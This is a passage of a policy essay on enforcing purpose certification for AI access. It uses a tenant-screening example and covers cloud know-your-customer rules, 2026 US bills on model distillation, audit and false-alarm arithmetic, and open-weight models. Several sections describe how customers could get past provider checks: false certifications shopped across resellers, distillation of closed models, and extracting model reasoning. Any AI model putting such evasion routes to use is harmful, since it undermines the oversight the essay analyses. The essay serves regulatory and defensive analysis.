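The Ohio property manager certifies that it rents out 300 apartments, expects about 1,000 applications a year, and has a named leasing agent review each recommendation before any letter goes out. The software firm verifies the manager's registration and checks the apartment count against county property records. It then assigns the manager an identifier, which reaches the router and the model provider along with the purpose "rental decision".

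By June the manager has sent 4,000 requests, and the software firm has to ask why. The manager may have bought another building or may be screening applicants for other landlords who have certified nothing. The provider could also notice the jump, because the manager's requests no longer look the same as every other landlord's.

In the autumn an auditor draws 20 of the manager's rejections at random and checks the software firm's log for letters that went out before anyone had opened the file. If the manager had automated one rejection in ten, the chance of finding at least one in the sample would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If it had automated all of them, checking a single file would be enough to find one.

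A leasing agent who opened the files without reading them would pass that test, but the auditor could also count how often the agent disagrees with the model. An agent who has followed all 1,000 of the model's recommendations probably isn't reviewing much, though it's hard to say what number would prove it.

Rejected applicants could help the regulator if each rejection letter had to name the reviewer. An applicant could then phone the reviewer and ask for the reasons. Most wouldn't bother, but a complaint from one who did would cost the regulator less than an audit.

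The data buyer would face more legal obstacles than it does now. The software firm has certified that it gives scores only to the landlords who requested them, so selling the spreadsheet would make that statement false. The buyer would break the law if it used the scores to assess anyone without certifying a listed purpose. If it only wanted to train a model on the paragraphs of reasons, the legality would depend on whether the list included training. Including training would be contentious because the choice affects competition between AI companies.

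### What researchers and officials have proposed

Most of the proposals so far concern who is using American computers or models, and they have little to say about purposes.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power for AI to check their customers' identities. The checks would apply only to customers whose use exceeded a threshold, which the government would set as a total number of calculations and revise as training became more efficient. Cloud companies could apply the threshold easily because they already bill by the hours each chip runs. They would also keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim also wanted the Commerce Department to build up staff who could run the scheme, and other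 countries to adopt similar rules.

Egan and Heim mainly argue that rented access is easier to control than hardware. An exporter can't recall a chip after shipping it, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment. A model provider can also cut off access, but it can't recall answers the model has already given. Egan and Heim's scheme doesn't cover running finished models. It might catch a company training a very large model on copied outputs, but a tenant-scoring model would be far below the threshold.

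### The Commerce Department's cloud rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a similar rule in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control over them. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks.

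The most useful part of the rule here is its treatment of resellers. An American reseller would have counted as a cloud provider and needed its own identification programme, though it could have adopted its supplier's. A provider could have dealt with a foreign reseller only if the reseller kept a written programme meeting the same standards. Each year, the provider would have had to certify its own programme to the department, list its foreign resellers, and report how many foreign customers' accounts it had not verified.

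If a provider received evidence that a foreign reseller was neglecting its programme, it would have had to act. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The proposal counted deliberately ignoring the facts as knowledge. Violations could have led to civil or criminal penalties.

The rule required verification only of foreign customers, so it would not have covered the property manager, which is American. It also applied only to services on which customers can run software they choose, which probably excludes an ordinary request to a language model.

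Critics doubted that it would work even for its intended targets. Some who responded to an earlier consultation said that skilled attackers would get around identity checks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, supported the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that flaws in the proposals would make them ineffective. The i2Coalition, an industry group, asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that cloud companies be allowed to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. That would have cost little, but without a duty to verify the certifications, a cloud company could have accepted false statements much as ChoicePoint did.

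The rule has not taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as not enacted, and the department doesn't appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn it since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the requirements for foreign resellers, so those requirements would probably need a new legal basis.

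### The 2026 bills and sanctions plans

Congress may provide that basis in the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to export-controlled technology. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Senate does not seem to have voted on it. In June, FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the bill, argued that closing the cloud loophole requires know-your-customer duties for cloud providers.

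A second bill, the U.S. Congress's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), deals with distillation, but only of "closed-source, American-owned" models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require the government to assess attempts to extract models' capabilities, publish a list of those responsible, and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

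Both bills will lapse if they haven't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Supporters could reintroduce them, but would have to start again in both houses.

Some narrower bills concern information. One from October would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Another would let AI companies share more information about distillation and other security threats, which would address their uncertainty about what they may tell each other (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). *US senators target China tech loopholes* (IANS, 2026) describes four more bills, introduced in August, on subjects such as export controls and tracking China's AI capabilities.

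The government could also act without Congress. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. But CNAS explained in early June that the department did not regard answering requests through an API as supplying a controlled item. An American provider might therefore be free to go on serving a listed company. (The department's order to Anthropic ten days later assumed a wider power.)

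CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency over distillation and use economic sanctions law. The government would first freeze the assets of resellers involved in known campaigns and bar American companies from serving the Chinese developers. If the developers kept distilling, it would freeze their assets too. Resellers often close and reopen under new names, so CNAS would also have providers look harder at any new reseller that shares staff, payment channels or servers with a sanctioned one.

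None of this had happened by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its product, for instance by preventing users from altering a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

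These measures might help the government punish a foreign company that copies Claude, but they wouldn't require an Ohio landlord to certify anything. For housing, the most promising legal basis is probably credit reporting law, which may already cover the software firm. Congress could amend that law to require certification of human review, without creating a new system for all of AI.

### How much of the rule survives

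The numbers in these calculations are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how well AI intermediaries enforce rules. Suppose the housing rule has to pass through four links: from the provider to the router, then to the software firm, the property manager and the leasing agent. If each link enforces the rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would hold through all four links in 0.9^4, or about 66%, of cases. For it to hold in 90% of cases, each link would have to enforce it about 97.4% of the time.

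The result depends on the assumption that the links fail independently. The rule would survive in 90% of cases if all four links failed in exactly the same cases, and in only 60% if no two ever failed in the same case. Failures probably cluster, since a careless software firm may attract careless landlords. Clustering would raise the overall survival rate, but the failures would be mostly among the customers most likely to break the rule.

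More false certifications get through when liars can try several intermediaries. Suppose there are 20 resellers, each of which rejects a false certification 95% of the time, again independently. A liar who tries them all gets past at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Fourteen attempts give a better than even chance.

Real resellers wouldn't all be equally strict. If 19 rejected 99% of false certifications and one rejected only half, their average rejection rate would be almost 97%, but a liar who tried all 20 would still succeed 59% of the time. The shell-company experiments found large differences in strictness between providers, and a customer needs only one that doesn't ask for identification.

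Resellers could reduce the problem by sharing their rejections. If the first rejection barred an applicant everywhere, the liar's chance of getting access would fall from 64% to 5%. But the resellers would have to recognise an applicant who reapplied under another name. An honest firm that one reseller rejected by mistake would also lose access to all 20, so a shared list would need a quick appeal to someone other than that reseller.

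### What would deter a liar

A false certification doesn't pay, on average, if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain:

*p × F > g*

Here *p* is the probability that the authorities detect the lie and enforce the penalty, *F* is the penalty, and *g* is what the liar gains. If lying is worth $50,000 and the authorities detect and penalize 2% of lies, the penalty must exceed $2.5 million.

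A $2.5 million fine is very large for a small software firm. A firm with $200,000 in assets can't lose more than $200,000 in fines, so with a 2% chance of detection its expected loss is at most $4,000. Raising the fine to $5 million would not deter it any further. The maximum penalty under US credit reporting law from 2009 was $3,500 per violation, and at that rate a court would have to count at least 715 violations to reach $2.5 million.

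Better detection is more useful. At 20% detection, the penalty would only need to exceed $250,000. The property manager's gain would also be much smaller than $50,000. If a proper review takes ten minutes and the leasing agent earns $30 an hour, skipping 1,000 reviews saves about $5,000 a year. With 20% detection, a penalty above $25,000 would then be enough, and the company could pay it.

The same penalty wouldn't deter a large developer that hoped to save months of research by copying a model. If the developer had no assets that American courts could reach, *F* might be close to zero however often investigators caught it. The formula also assumes that people know the odds and care about them, which is doubtful for a landlord who has never heard of an audit. Audits would deter people only if the regulator publicised them.

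### False alarms

Suppose a provider has a million customers, 1,000 of whom are violating its rules, and a detector that flags 95% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag 950 violators and 9,990 honest customers, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. If the provider closed every flagged account automatically, it would cut off more than ten honest customers for each violator.

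A second check could help a lot. If reviewers examined every flagged account and were as accurate as the detector, they would confirm about 902 violators and wrongly accuse about 100 honest customers, so 90% of the remaining accusations would be correct. This again assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent of the detector's. A reviewer who only looked at the pattern that set off the detector would repeat many of its mistakes.

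A closed list of purposes would also make flags more reliable. Suppose 10,000 customers have certified a sensitive purpose, and 500 of them are violating its conditions. The same detector would correctly flag 475 customers and wrongly flag 95, so 83% of flags would be right before anyone reviewed them. Flags would be more reliable only because violations are more common in this group. The search would miss the other 500 violators, who certified nothing.

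### Who should choose the auditor

The auditors themselves may have reasons to find nothing. The best evidence is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its emissions. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licences. But plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them.

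Duflo and colleagues included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half of them to a different system, in which the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the work and left a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

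Under the old system, auditors reported pollution readings just below the legal limit for many plants. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary of the experiment (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Across all pollutants, 29% of audits in the comparison group falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

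The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come only from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants improved the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

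The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the pay or the repeat visits. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Checking a human review is harder than checking a chimney's emissions, because an engineer can repeat the measurement two weeks later, but nobody can go back and observe what a leasing agent was thinking during the review.

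Still, the result is a strong reason not to let the software firm choose who audits it or its landlords. Facebook hired its own privacy assessor, and the assessments didn't expose its problems with developers. The model provider would be a poor choice too, because it earns money from the customers under audit and competes with some of them. The regulator could instead assign auditors by lot, paid for by a small levy on intermediaries, and have a second auditor repeat some of the work.

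### Privacy

A certification scheme would create new records of who uses AI for sensitive work. The Commerce Department's proposed 2024 rule would have required cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and keep them for at least two years after an account closed. A scheme that also recorded purposes would be more intrusive. Few people would want a list of landlords, but a list of security testers and the systems they worked on would attract hackers, and perhaps police who wanted it for another purpose.

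Egan and Heim argue that their plan needs no privacy trade-off, because cloud companies already know how much computing each customer uses. Their argument is convincing for chip-hours, but a provider doesn't already know whether a leasing agent reads the files. The proposed scheme can only limit the loss of privacy, by exempting most customers, passing pseudonyms up the chain and leaving names with the firm that already has them. The Commerce Department made a similar compromise when it decided not to require national identity numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

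### Small and foreign customers

Paperwork costs small firms proportionally more than large ones, and foreign customers may find it harder to prove who they are. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports the worry that honest AI developers would move to cloud companies outside the US to avoid the 2024 rule. Those who couldn't move might lose access, because a router that can't verify a clinic in Nairobi cheaply will have a reason to refuse it, much as banks dropped money-transfer firms.

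The Commerce Department proposed letting small resellers adopt their supplier's identification programme, which would save them from writing their own. A public fund for audits would also help. A regulator could also require written reasons for every refusal and publish refusal rates by country, so that a router with an unusually high rate would have to explain it.

Certification might let in some people whom cruder rules exclude. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to American cloud computing, partly because providers could monitor customers and restrict only the dangerous ones. A provider might similarly accept a vetted university in a country it now blocks. But providers would have little incentive to do this, because a few foreign universities bring in little money compared with the trouble they could cause.

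### Power over rivals

A model provider that decides which purposes need approval can use that power against competitors. The bill on model theft shows how a government could make this worse. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports action against large-scale extraction but wants changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research. Sun Media's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the criticism, explains that the bill defines extraction largely by breaches of companies' terms of service. Critics would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, because the government might otherwise depend on what AI companies choose to disclose.

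These changes seem right. If breaking a company's terms can lead to federal sanctions, the company can widen the sanctions by editing its terms. For the same reason, a legislature should write the closed list of purposes and be very cautious about including model training. A hospital that trains a small model on Claude's answers may be breaking Anthropic's terms, but the public has little reason to care.

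Providers can reply that large-scale fraudulent copying does real damage and is hard to prove in public without revealing how they detected it. An independent auditor could examine the evidence confidentially, which would be slower than taking the provider's word but fairer to the accused company.

### Open-weight models

The chain works only if someone controls access to the model, and nobody controls access to an open-weight model once it is public. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 made this a political issue in July 2026. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reports that a senior official accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's model to build K3. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that the release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. If the accusation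 is true, people can now use the capabilities Moonshot copied without an account with Anthropic or anyone else.

Tenant screening doesn't need a particularly powerful model, so the software firm could run an open one on a rented server. Suppose 30% of the landlords who would otherwise use the certified chain switched to that product, and the chain preserved the rule for 66% of the rest. The rule would then reach about 46% of the original group (0.7 × 0.66). The landlords who switched would probably include many of those who wanted to skip the review, so the real loss could be worse. Stricter checks on the chain would also give more landlords a reason to switch.

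A ban on open models looks unlikely. According to Zhou, Washington is relying on technical defences, limits on government purchases and competition from American models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. More American open models would give the software firm more ways to avoid certification.

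For housing, the best answer is to attach the duty to the decision instead of the model. A statute could require landlords to have a person review every automated rejection and to certify the review to the screening product's supplier. This duty would apply whether the product runs on Claude or Kimi, and the landlord would still have a business address, tenants who can complain and property that a court can seize. The model provider would drop out of the chain, but the software firm and the auditor would remain.

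This works much less well against someone who uses an open model privately to write malware. No software firm supplies the product, and the victims may never learn who attacked them. Certification can still restrict such a person's access to the most capable closed models, which gives defenders some time before open models catch up. How much time depends partly on how well providers prevent distillation.
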